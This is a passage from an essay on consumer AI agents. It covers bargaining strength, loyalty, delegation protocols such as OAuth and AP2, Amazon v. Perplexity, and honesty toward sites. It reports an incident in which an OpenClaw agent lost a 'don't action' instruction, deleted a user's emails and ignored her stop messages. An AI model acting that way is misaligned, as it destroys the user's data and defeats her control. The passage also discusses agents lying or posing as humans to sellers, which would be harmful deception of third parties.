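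Zhu and colleagues measured how much money people lose when their agent is the weaker negotiator. They had nine models bargain over real cars, houses and electronic devices with known retail prices. Compared with deals in which DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models, played both sides, buyers using one of three weaker models against it paid 1.1 to 2.1 percent more, and sellers using one received 7 to 14 percent less. The choice of model generally mattered more for the seller than for the buyer. If this holds for hotels, a hotel gains more by upgrading its agent than a traveller gains by upgrading hers. Weak buyer agents were also more likely to exceed their budgets. Qwen2.5-7B did so at a rate of 11.8 percent, against 1.7 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

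Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 test in which AI agents traded employees' real belongings. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then traded for a week with no further input from them. Each person had $100 to spend. The company ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Opus or by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was binding. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

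Anthropic compared the same items across the four markets and estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and that an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. One broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. These gaps are much wider than those Zhu and colleagues found for buyers, perhaps because second-hand goods have no retail price to keep both sides near the same figure. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect, so there was no evidence that users could make up for a weaker model this way.

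The people with Haiku, the weaker model, did not seem to notice the price gap. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred what Opus had bought and sold for them and 11 preferred Haiku's results, a split that chance could easily produce. They could see the outcomes of all four markets when they answered, which ordinary users could not. Some may reasonably have cared more about getting an item they liked than about a few dollars. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and the company was studying its own models, so the size of the price gap may not carry over to other markets. The failure to notice it seems more likely to carry over, because strangers with less information would probably not notice more.

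The traveller might do better to leave a mediocre agent alone than to haggle herself or edit each of its messages. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three and could use an AI as an adviser, a coach or a delegate that acted for them. There was suggestive evidence that delegating helped the individual. The AI's proposals created more value for the group than people's own, but people who received them only as advice often changed or ignored them.

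### Loyal but outmatched

Claude Haiku 4.5's users lost money even though nobody paid it to favour the other side, so it would pass the test of removing the commission. Loyalty concerns whose interests guide the agent's choices. *Representation* is how well the agent advances those interests against whoever it faces, so it depends on the opponent. In Anthropic's markets, Opus sellers got $18.63 on average from Opus buyers and $24.18 from Haiku buyers. A Haiku buyer that might do well against another Haiku would become a bad representative against a stronger seller, without any change in its allegiance.

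The two qualities can also conflict when someone chooses an agent. Kapoor and colleagues want agents that run on the user's own machine, out of a platform's control. Zhu and colleagues worry about that case, in which a consumer with a small model on her own device faces a merchant with a large one in a data centre. If their figure of about 2 percent held for hotels, the loyal but weaker agent would cost the traveller about 9 euros on a 430-euro room, more than the 6 she lost to a commission in the earlier example. She can't know either number, but if she could, she might rationally prefer the stronger agent with slightly divided loyalties.

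It is less clear whether a provider is disloyal when it gives her the weaker model to save on computing. The saving affects what she gets, but a lawyer who works ten hours for a modest agreed fee has not betrayed the client, even if a hundred hours would have produced a better result. The provider is at fault, if at all, for letting her believe she has the better negotiator or for switching models without telling her. Disclosure is more useful here than it was for sponsored books, because she can act on it before the bargaining starts. She can pay for a stronger model, or tell a weak one not to haggle and to choose among hotels that post the same price for everyone. With posted prices, her agent could lose her money only by searching badly.

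## Specifying the agent's authority in protocols

A traveller can tell her agent not to haggle, or to wait for her approval before it pays, but these limits work only while the language model follows them. She could instead have software outside the model enforce the limits, as a bank does when it declines a charge above 450 euros. Both methods define the agent's *authority*, the actions she has permitted it to take, but they fail in different circumstances.

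### The instruction that an agent lost

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, a Meta researcher. She had asked it to go through her inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to", according to her account, reproduced in Willison (2026). *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the same arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the program running the agent replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary. Yue says her instruction disappeared at this point. The agent began deleting emails in bulk and kept going after she sent three messages from her phone, between 6:01 and 6:03, telling it to stop. She had to run to the computer that hosted it. Goldman reports that the agent deleted her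 entire inbox, while the OECD's AI incident database entry, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

The agent had a credential that allowed it to delete emails, and the only restriction was a sentence in the model's input. Email services can also issue read-only credentials. If the agent had been given one, the service would have refused every deletion, whatever the summary left out. Yue would then have had to delete the emails herself, or grant a second credential after seeing the agent's list. That is less convenient, but it allows the service to enforce "suggest, then wait."

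An agent also has to follow a limit in its prompt at every step. Goldman quotes Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, who says that a system with 95 percent accuracy per step becomes chaotic over twenty steps. If its errors are independent, it completes all twenty correctly only 36 percent of the time. A bank's spending limit is as reliable on the twentieth charge as on the first, because the bank only compares two numbers. But a bank can enforce only what it can recognise, so it can decline a charge because it is 460 euros but not because the room is above a nightclub.

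*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining the two methods. The user states her limits in ordinary language, a model turns them into structured rules, she reviews the rules, and conventional software enforces them. The rules would mainly limit *resources*, such as accounts, folders and websites, because software can list these, while an open-ended task can take too many forms to list. For the Lisbon trip, the rules might let the agent read the calendar and use one booking site, and block everything else. The translation is the weak step. If the model turns "stay out of my work accounts" into a list that omits one of them, the software will enforce the wrong list. The paper leaves the reliability of this step to future work.

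### Access tokens and delegation credentials

Many web services already enforce limits through OAuth 2.0, a standard from 2012 that lets one program use a person's account at another service without learning her password. For example, to check the traveller's dates in her calendar, the agent sends her to the calendar service's own page, where she logs in and sees what the agent is requesting. If she agrees, the service issues an *access token*, a string of characters that stands for a particular permission, or *scope*, in this case reading her events. The agent sends the token with each request, and the service refuses anything outside the scope, such as deleting a meeting.

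South and colleagues apply the same idea to payment. A traveller could paste her card number into the prompt and tell the agent her budget, but then the model would be the only safeguard. They prefer that she authorise the agent at a booking service that stores the card securely and enforces a spending limit. However, the service decides which scopes exist, and it may offer a scope for making bookings without one that caps them at 450 euros. An OAuth extension from 2023 allows finer permissions, such as permission to pay a stated amount, but only where the service supports it.

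*AI Identity* (2026) points out that OAuth assumes a person is present to give consent and that one program then deals with one service. Access can continue after the person goes offline, as OAuth's designers intended. The first assumption fails when an agent needs a new permission while the user is away. The second fails when the traveller's agent passes the job to a specialist hotel agent, and the booking platform receives a request from software the traveller has never heard of. Without changes to OAuth, developers end up letting the agent reuse the user's own token or giving it a broad, permanent key.

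An agent that uses its user's credentials looks like the user to the site. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that the site then can't refuse a request that goes beyond what she delegated, and that a court has no record connecting a harmful action to the party responsible. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends tokens that contain two identities, one for the user who delegated the task and one for the agent performing it. South and colleagues' design uses three:

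- The *user's ID token* comes from the service she logs in with and establishes who she is.
- The *agent ID token* identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- The *delegation token*, which the user signs, links the other two and specifies what the agent may do, when the permission expires and how she can revoke it.

If an agent's credentials included its spending limit, a booking platform could see that a 520-euro reservation exceeds the traveller's limit and refuse it. The platform would also learn that her limit is 450 euros, which her agent should keep from anyone selling her a room. South and colleagues discuss credentials that reveal only the facts a given site needs, but a platform needs to see the limit to enforce it. Someone other than the seller therefore has to check the limit if it is to stay secret from sellers.

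OAuth 2.0 is used across the web, but its successor, OAuth 2.1, was still a draft in August 2026, and delegation credentials for agents are mostly proposals. *AI Identity* reports that industry guidelines and a project at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) both identify the lack of a standard format for delegation chains as an obstacle to companies adopting agents. NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry-led standards, community-led protocols and research. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, the initiative's first product was a concept paper on whether OAuth and similar standards could be extended to agents. The AI AGENT Act, a bill from Senator Mark Warner, would direct NIST to develop credentials that expire and that users can revoke.

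### Signed requests and tools

A browser sends its name with each request as plain text, which any other program can copy. Sites that block a bot by name therefore depend on the bot giving its real one. Web Bot Auth, a method that an IETF working group took up in 2025, replaces the name with a cryptographic signature. The provider publishes a public key, its agent signs each request with the matching private key, and the site verifies the signature. The signature identifies the company whose software sent the request, but not the user or what she has permitted. This partly protects her privacy, since a permanent identifier for her agent would let hotels link all her visits. Genasci Smith and colleagues likewise prefer short-lived credentials for single tasks to a persistent identity.

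Other protocols change what the agent can do on a site by letting the site offer *tools*, which are functions with a name, a description and a list of inputs. A hotel platform might offer one tool to search for rooms and another to book a room at a stated price. A simple program could then block any call to the booking tool with a price above 450 euros. If the agent clicked on the screen instead, both the agent and any program supervising it would have to work out what each click would do.

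The most widely used protocol for such tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which a foundation within the Linux Foundation now manages. Anthropic launched it in November 2024 without a built-in way to check permissions. Later revisions added one based on OAuth, but it is still optional, and Genasci Smith and colleagues say it is implemented unevenly. They add that MCP neither restricts how companies use the data they collect through it nor obliges anyone to be loyal to the user.

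WebMCP, a separate proposal, lets an ordinary web page offer tools to an agent in the visitor's browser, where the visitor may already be logged in. It is a draft from a W3C community group and not yet a W3C standard. Google put an early preview into Chrome in February 2026. With either protocol, the site decides which tools exist. A platform could offer a search tool that returns only its ten "recommended" rooms. An agent that relied on this tool would act more predictably than one clicking around the page, but might never see the best room.

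### A mandate for the Lisbon room

A payment protocol can specify a purchase more precisely than a general permission to book can. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, is built on the *mandate*, a signed, machine-readable record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or do. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, each purchase has a checkout mandate, which covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate, which covers how it may pay. A mandate is *open* while it contains only limits, and *closed* once it refers to a particular purchase.

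Suppose the traveller goes to bed and leaves her agent to book. The process would run as follows:

1. The agent drafts two open mandates from her request.
2. A *trusted surface*, a screen that no language model controls, shows them to her, and she approves them, for example with a fingerprint.
3. The agent chooses a room, and the booking platform signs an offer with the details and the price.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that offer and attaches the open ones.
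5. The *credential provider*, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment mandates and releases a payment token for this purchase.
6. The platform checks the checkout mandates and starts the payment, and its payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this purchase.

The open mandates might contain these fields:

| Field | Value for the Lisbon trip | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout: allowed merchants | The booking platform | The platform |
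| Checkout: line items | One of twelve listed room offers | The platform |
| Payment: amount range | At most 45,000 cents, in euros | Credential provider, and the card network if involved |
| Payment: allowed payees | The booking platform | Credential provider, and the card network if involved |
| Payment: allowed instruments | One of her cards | Credential provider, and the card network if involved |
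| Payment: reference | A code computed from the checkout mandate, which links the two | Credential provider, and the card network if involved |
| Both: agent's key | The public key of her agent | Everyone who verifies the mandate |
| Both: expiry | Midnight tomorrow | Everyone who verifies the mandate |

This division keeps her 450-euro limit from the platform while it sets its price. The limit appears in the payment mandate, which the agent sends to the credential provider after the platform has signed the price. A platform that processes its own payments might still see the limit afterwards. It could no longer raise the price of this room, but it could use the limit to price her next trip.

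The line items also offer some protection against pre-ticked insurance. The basket must match the approved items exactly, so an extra insurance policy should make the check fail. But the platform that sells the insurance also checks the basket. If it let the policy through, the signed records would show this in a dispute, though AP2 leaves the dispute procedure to others. A city tax that the hotel collects at the front desk falls outside the mandate, so the trip could still cost more than 450 euros.

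In one arrangement that AP2 permits, merchants and wallets trust the agent's provider to sign an open mandate with its own key, rather than the traveller's, after she approves. The evidence of what she agreed to then comes from the provider. If she suspects that the provider steered her, she would probably prefer a signature from her bank's app or a separate wallet.

AP2 is still at version 0.2 and has minor flaws. For instance, its documentation defines the amount range as a whole number of cents but gives 100.50 as an example. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, where two working groups are continuing to standardise it. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says Mastercard has contributed a related system, Verifiable Intent, which gives banks and merchants portable proof of what a user approved. Lumar's *AP2*, a software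 vendor's guide, rated adoption as "early pilots" in July 2026.

### Two rooms that satisfy the same mandate

AP2's existing fields cannot express "a hotel in Lisbon for three nights". They identify products by number, which is why the mandate above lists twelve particular offers. The protocol does allow new kinds of limit. Suppose the travel industry adds one for cities and dates, and the traveller signs a mandate for a hotel in Lisbon for three nights at no more than 450 euros. The platform and the wallet would approve the hotel that suits her best, but they would also approve the hotel that pays her agent's provider a commission, or a room above a nightclub at 449 euros, because all three satisfy the mandate.

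A mandate specifies the agent's authority as a set *F* of permitted bookings, and the parties that verify it check whether the chosen booking *r* is in *F*. A loyal agent would choose the booking in *F* with the highest value to the user, *u*(*r*). The mandate does not contain *u*, so nobody who checks it can tell whether the agent was loyal.

AP2 is designed on the assumption that nobody can prevent prompt injection, and it treats every language model as a potential attacker. It is meant to keep the damage within strict bounds "even if the LLM fails to make the optimal choice". Like the designs that separate planning from reading, it restricts what a misled model can do. This is useful because a hijacked agent could not spend 2,000 euros or pay a stranger. Within the bounds, the traveller can still lose the difference between the best permitted room and the worst. If the best room is worth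 80 euros more to her than its price and the nightclub room is worth 50 euros less than its price, she can lose 130 euros even when every signature is valid.

She can reduce that loss by tightening the mandate, for example by requiring free cancellation. Each new limit leaves the provider less discretion but may exclude the room she would have liked best. A mandate for one particular room leaves the provider no discretion, but somebody has to choose the room before she signs.

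Listing twelve offers has the same weakness, because the agent draws up the list. An agent that favoured certain hotels in return for payment could leave out the best one, and the traveller would knowingly approve the twelve it listed. If she complained later, the mandate would be good evidence that she had authorised the booking, but it would not record the missing hotel.

### Adding preferences to the mandate

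Anyone can define a new limit for AP2 by giving it a name, a data format and a procedure for checking it. A minimum guest rating would be easy to add, because the platform can check it against the room being booked. "The best room for me" would be harder to add, because no single offer contains enough information to check it.

Suppose the traveller would pay 5 cents more for every metre closer to her conference. She could ask the agent to minimise the price plus 5 cents per metre of distance. A room at 420 euros, 300 metres away, scores 435, and one at 395 euros, 1,000 metres away, scores 445, so the agent should book the first. Anyone with both offers can verify that choice, but the first hotel has only its own offer, and her wallet has only the one she is paying for.

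An agent could solve part of this problem by keeping the signed offers it rejected. An auditor could then recompute the scores and catch an agent that booked the second room for its commission. The auditor still would not know about hotels the agent never opened, so the provider could influence which hotels the agent looks at. The formula would also have to be kept secret from sellers, because a hotel that knew the formula and its rival's price could raise its own price from 420 to just under 430 euros and still win the booking.

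The hardest part is probably writing the formula. The shoppers in the sweater study needed examples or explanations before they could state some of their preferences, and few people could say how much money a metre is worth to them. The agent could propose the numbers, but then a provider that profits from certain hotels would help define what counts as a good one. A formula like this might work for someone who books the same kind of trip every month and can correct it over time, but for one weekend in Lisbon, writing it would take more work than choosing the hotel.

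### Preference languages that sites ignored

Earlier attempts to make preferences machine-readable mostly concerned privacy. The most ambitious was the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), which W3C made a standard in 2002. A site described its data practices in a fixed vocabulary, and the browser compared them with the user's stated preferences. A companion language, APPEL, which never got beyond a draft, let users write rules for when the browser would allow, limit or block a request. Rakesh Agrawal and colleagues at IBM showed in 2003 that users could directly state only which practices were unacceptable, and that even simple preferences were hard to express in APPEL.

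P3P's more serious problem was that nobody checked whether sites told the truth. Internet Explorer used a short coded version of a site's policy to decide whether to block its cookies, so sites had a reason to publish whatever code would get their cookies through. In 2010 Pedro Leon, Lorrie Cranor and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon examined more than 33,000 sites with such codes and found errors in about a third. Thousands had copied the same invalid code, recommended as a way around the blocking. W3C declared P3P obsolete in 2018.

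Do Not Track, which browsers began to offer in 2011, was much simpler. It sent each site a single signal that the user did not want to be tracked. A W3C working group spent years trying to settle how sites should respond to it, while advertisers and privacy advocates disagreed even about what counted as tracking. Microsoft turned the signal on by default in Internet Explorer 10, and advertisers argued that it no longer reflected the user's choice. When the group closed in 2019, few sites honoured the signal, and compliance had always been largely voluntary.

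Global Privacy Control, launched in 2020, is almost as simple as Do Not Track. It tells a site not to sell or share the user's data, but unlike with Do Not Track, California's privacy rules require businesses to treat the signal as a valid opt-out. In 2022, the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay 1.2 million dollars to settle a case brought partly over its failure to do so. IEEE 7012, a standard published early in 2026, reverses the usual arrangement in which the site writes the terms. The user's software offers the site one of a small set of published privacy agreements, the site accepts or declines, and both keep a record. The standard is too new to judge, but it does not itself require sites to accept.

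APPEL failed partly because it was too complicated, but Do Not Track also failed, and it conveyed only one bit of information. In both cases, the companies receiving the preference made money by disregarding it. Global Privacy Control has done better because the law gives some of those companies a reason to comply. A preference about hotels has the advantage that the traveller's own agent has to follow it, and the hotels need not agree. But if the agent's provider earns commissions, it has much the same incentive to disregard the preference as an advertiser receiving Do Not Track. A better language for preferences would not remove that incentive, though it would make it easier to detect when the provider departs from them.

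### One role for every agent

In *What's Missing in the ‘Agentic’ Story*, Nottingham proposes extending the browsers' collective bargain to AI agents, so that each user doesn't have to write down what she wants. Agents would have a standard role, with constraints so normal that people can depend on how an agent behaves. He contrasts this with cookie banners, which make each person negotiate with each site until she gives up. He also thinks confining an agent's code to a secure compartment is not enough, because "sandboxing isn't bargaining". If every agent may ask for intrusive permissions, people will tire of refusing and grant them.

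Sites would benefit too. A hotel now has little idea whether an agent will use its data for one booking or store and republish it. With a standard role, it would know roughly what to expect from any conforming agent, as it does from a browser. Nottingham expects agents to do well without such a role inside companies, where contracts govern how they behave, but the traveller has no comparable contract with the dozens of hotels her agent visits.

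He suggests that the constraints might involve standard tools, permission models and sandboxing, but does not draft them. For hotel bookings, a standard role might forbid an agent from revealing the traveller's limit to a seller, and require it to keep a record of the offers it rejected. It might also forbid the provider from accepting payments that depend on which hotel the agent picks. Such a rule protects the traveller's interest without anyone having to define it, because it removes an influence that has nothing to do with her.

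The main objection, which Nottingham raises himself, is that it is too early to fix the role. Any role would restrict how people use AI while they are still finding out what it can do, and the balance of interests is easy to get wrong. His example is Amazon's decision to let police use its Ring doorbell cameras, which he calls disastrously wrong, though the company thought it was plainly good. A role written in 2026 might suit agents that click through web pages but make little sense if most bookings soon go through tools. Large providers could also write their present business models into the standard, since they would have the most engineers to send to the meetings.

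Waiting also has risks. Genasci Smith and colleagues point to smartphones, whose early software left users' data largely open to app developers. Apple and Google restricted this access only after several years, multiple scandals and intervention by the Federal Trade Commission, and by then an industry of data brokers had formed around it. Companies that earn commissions through agents will likewise resist a ban more strongly once they depend on the money. This is a reason to agree soon on a few constraints that make sense for any agent, such as keeping the user's limit secret, and to leave the rest open.

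More time would also not make it possible to enforce an agent's loyalty through code alone. A browser maker can meet many of its obligations to users in code, for example by refusing to send a certain cookie, and outsiders can test whether it does. The constraints on tools and permissions that Nottingham suggests can be enforced and tested in the same way. Code can stop an agent from calling a booking tool without approval, but it cannot show that a commission had no effect on how a model ranked two permitted hotels. A standard role could therefore define an agent's authority, much as browsers have defined what a page may do, but a rule about loyalty would still require somebody to audit the agent's choices.

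## What the agent owes to sites and other people

An agent can ignore every commission and stay within its mandate, yet still lie to a hotelier to get a lower price. Loyalty requires it to put the traveller's interests before the hotelier's, but doesn't settle whether it owes the hotelier anything. People who have worked on web standards for years disagree about whether even browsers owe anything to anyone other than their users.

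### Whether a user agent also serves sites

W3C's *Privacy Principles* expect a user agent to work exclusively in its user's interest, so a site's interests count only where serving them also benefits the user. W3C does rank people who write web pages second, after users, but that ranking is guidance for the web's designers, not for an individual user's browser.

In *What's Missing in the 'Agentic' Story*, Nottingham writes that the browser balances the user's interests against those of the sites she visits and is "an agent for them too". For instance, sites want their pages to look as designed, but some users need tools that change how pages look. Users don't want sites to track them, but sites need some indication of how people use their pages. Standards bodies negotiate compromises over these conflicts, and he describes the result as effectively a global treaty between sites and users.

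The two accounts mostly recommend the same behaviour, because W3C can defend nearly any concession to sites by arguing that users need sites to keep publishing. They differ when an individual user would benefit from withdrawing a concession. Suppose the traveller tells her agent to hide all advertisements on a booking platform. W3C's account would let the agent do so simply because she asked. Nottingham does not discuss ad blocking, but his treaty would give the platform some grounds to object, because it relied on showing advertisements when it published its listings for free. The agent could still refuse to let advertisers track her.

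An autonomous agent can have the same effect without blocking anything, because it reads the page and she never sees it. Perplexity, an AI company that Amazon sued over its shopping agent, said Amazon objected because agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. SiliconANGLE (2025) also suggested that tens of billions of dollars in advertising could be the real issue. Under W3C's account, a user has no duty to look at anything. A blind person's screen reader also reads pages without viewing them, and nobody thinks it owes the site a human viewer. On Nottingham's account, a site that loses both its audience and information about it could reasonably ask for something in return, such as a small fee or a count of agents' visits.

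Both accounts support keeping a commitment made to obtain a service, such as accepting a non-refundable rate, but for different reasons. On W3C's account, the agent should keep it because users benefit from being able to bind themselves. But one agent inventing a complaint to get a refund, undetected, would hardly change what hotels offer, so this reason supports a general policy better than it supports honoring a single booking. If the agent also owes something to the hotel, even a single breach wrongs the hotel.

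Amazon's terms of service forbid unauthorised AI agents, and its customers have agreed to those terms. Although Nottingham gives sites more standing, his reasoning counts against this clause. He thinks individuals lose when they negotiate with sites one at a time, and a clause that every customer accepts unread is a clear example. The TAG's idea of a credible commitment does not obviously cover the clause either, because it limits which software may represent a person, not just what she can do with one film, as a copy restriction does.

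Much of the dispute disappears if the treaty sets the limits of the agent's role and the agent is loyal to the person it acts for within those limits. A lawyer follows the court's rules, including some that protect the other side, but represents only the client. An agent could likewise accept limits negotiated with sites and still choose a hotel solely in the traveller's interest. Calling it "an agent for them too" would be misleading, because an agent that served both sides could not try to get her the lowest price.

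### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main court case about agents and sites is Amazon's suit against Perplexity over the assistant in its Comet browser. About a year before suing, Amazon reportedly asked Perplexity to stop using its agents in the Amazon store. Perplexity agreed, then started again when it released Comet, according to SiliconANGLE. Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter before suing on 4 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping for a real person. The suit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law with criminal and civil penalties, and on California's equivalent law.

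The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes how the assistant works, as the appeals court understood it:

1. The browser, running on the user's own computer, requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers reply with an instruction, such as which button to press.
4. The assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which contacts Amazon again.

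Perplexity's servers therefore choose the steps without ever contacting Amazon's servers.

An earlier case supported Amazon's position. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords. A third party that keeps accessing the platform after a cease-and-desist letter then breaks the CFAA, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case continues. She thought the question was close but found that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised Perplexity's access, whatever its customers had permitted (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). She barred Perplexity's agents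 from Amazon's protected systems and ordered the company to delete the customer data they had collected there (Cooley, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

On appeal, Perplexity argued that the injunction would let platforms use criminal law to block competing technology that their own users had chosen, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026). Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, joined EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) in support of Perplexity. Browser makers have an interest in the outcome because browsers also enter sites on a user's behalf, using code the maker wrote.

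The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on 4 August 2026. To "access" a computer under the CFAA, a person must gain entry to it. Perplexity's servers had not done so, because only the user's browser communicated with Amazon. The court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon with the assistant's help, rather than Perplexity gaining entry by using the assistant as its tool. The assistant itself could not violate the law, which applies to persons, because it is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", as quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026).

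This reading was also supported by the rule that courts resolve ambiguities in criminal statutes against liability, since a ruling for Amazon could have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access. The law's purpose supported it too, because Congress wrote the CFAA to stop hacking, which is quite different from buying toothpaste through one's own account.

Perplexity had compared its assistant to a browser that fills in an address automatically. According to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), Amazon replied that the assistant is not a passive feature, because Perplexity's servers send it instructions for navigating the store. Amazon had a point, since the assistant decides what to click, while autofill only enters what the user has already decided. The court left open whether a developer with more control over its agent might itself be accessing a site,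 and did not define how much control that would take. Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments at the end of McCarthy's article, expects this uncertainty to lead to inconsistent decisions and high legal costs.

The judges also wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they did not consider whether Perplexity might be liable in tort. They did not need to decide whether the access was authorised or whether Amazon had suffered the $5,000 loss that the CFAA requires. A footnote left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service.

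Amazon petitioned the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had "degraded website owners’ ability to set the terms" for agents (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). At a hearing on 20 November, the trial judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). By 1 December she had cut parts of the amended suit but allowed claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).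 The August ruling depended on which computer contacted Amazon, so a version of the assistant that worked differently could lead to a different result.

### Who enters the site, and for whom

The court decided who accesses Amazon, but not whom the assistant serves. A taxi passenger is the one visiting the hotel, even if the driver chose it for a commission. If Perplexity took payments from sellers, their influence would enter at the third step above, where Perplexity's servers determine what to press. The instructions from those servers are the main evidence for judging the assistant's loyalty, even though the court treated them as insufficient to make Perplexity the visitor.

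Two Comet users sued Perplexity on 27 November 2026, according to CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*. They allege that the company kept collecting the address of every site they visited after they had switched the collection off. If this is true, Perplexity defended its users' right to choose their own software while ignoring the choices they made in it. The August ruling would not excuse this and would not have prevented it.

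An agent that is loyal to its user can also run into legal trouble over its access to sites. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the sites their tools use. A company whose agent runs entirely on its own servers cannot follow that advice. Kapoor and colleagues proposed running agents on either the user's own machine or a private cloud, and the ruling therefore gives a legal reason to prefer the user's machine.

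If the user counts as the visitor, the legal risk may shift to her. Goldman asks whether Amazon could bring claims against Perplexity's users, and the footnote about terms of service suggests one way it could. He warns that if sites can enforce any barrier they write into a contract, people may accidentally incur serious liability while running ordinary errands, but he also recognizes that site operators need some power to keep out hostile traffic. A loyal agent should tell the traveller when a site forbids agents, because she could lose her account over a booking she thought was routine.

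### An invented rival offer

Suppose a hotel quotes 380 euros but would accept 310. The agent falsely claims that another hotel has offered 320, and the hotel matches it. The lie saves the traveller 60 euros at the hotel's expense, even though the hotel still earns 10 euros more than its minimum.

A human agent may not invent a rival offer. Under American agency law, an agent's duty to obey covers only lawful instructions, and the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) holds agents liable for their own wrongs even when they act on orders. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corporation* (1952), the highest court in Massachusetts let a tenant sue a landlord who had invented a rival offer for the premises. A client has no right to tell such a lie herself, so she cannot authorise an agent to tell it for her.

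Professional ethics allows some bluffing. The American Bar Association's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct* forbid a lawyer to make a false statement of material fact to anyone. But according to a comment on that rule, claims about what a client would accept do not ordinarily count as statements of fact in a negotiation. A lawyer might therefore be allowed to say "my client won't go above 350" when the client would pay 450, but not to invent an offer from someone else.

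Web agents should probably meet a stricter standard than lawyers. The convention that lets lawyers misstate a client's limit works because both sides know it, and a small hotel answering messages from software may not. The agent also gains little from lying about the limit, since it can decline to share it. It can ask "Can you do better than 380?", which is honest and doesn't reveal the limit. If the agent has a rival offer, it could prove this with the signed offers used in Google's payment protocol, provided the other hotel allows its price to be shown.

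### Ten rooms for one traveller

The traveller might also ask her agent to reserve refundable rooms at ten hotels, watch the prices and reviews for a month, and cancel nine. Gabriel and Keeling would count this as a user gaining at society's expense. It is harder to say what rule the agent breaks, because each hotel's contract allows her to cancel for free.

Her instruction appears lawful, so under agency law a human agent would generally be expected to follow it. However, airlines commonly prohibit speculative and duplicate bookings and charge travel agencies that make them, because these bookings keep other passengers from taking seats that the agency knows nobody will use.

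The same reasoning helps separate fair hotel bookings from unfair ones. Free cancellation is for guests whose plans may change. A traveller deciding between two neighbourhoods can fairly hold a room in each for a few days, since she may want either. If she books ten rooms for the same three nights, she already knows she will cancel nine. If the hotels' forms ask her to confirm that she intends to stay, her agent would also be making nine false statements. The agent should explain this and offer to hold two rooms. If she points out that every hotel's terms permit the ten bookings, the agent has a weaker case for refusing than it had with the invented offer.

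### Hiding that it is software

An agent can conceal that it is software by staying silent, by disguising its traffic as a person's, or by ticking a box labeled "I am not a robot". Staying silent differs morally from the other two in much the same way as declining to reveal a price limit differs from inventing an offer.

Agency law has long allowed a human agent to buy something without revealing that he acts for somebody else, although he is then personally bound by the contract. The law does not generally let him deny having a principal when he knows that the seller would refuse to deal with her. A web agent usually conceals itself rather than its principal, since the hotel has the traveller's name but does not know that software typed it. A human assistant who fills in a form for his employer does not normally announce himself either. Silence therefore seems acceptable by default, but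 a false answer to a direct question does not. Disguise is closer to the false answer if its purpose is to defeat a check. The agent has more reason to disclose that it is software when it converses with a receptionist, because people respond differently when they think they are talking to a person. Since 2019, California has restricted the use of bots that pretend to be human in order to deceive someone into a sale.

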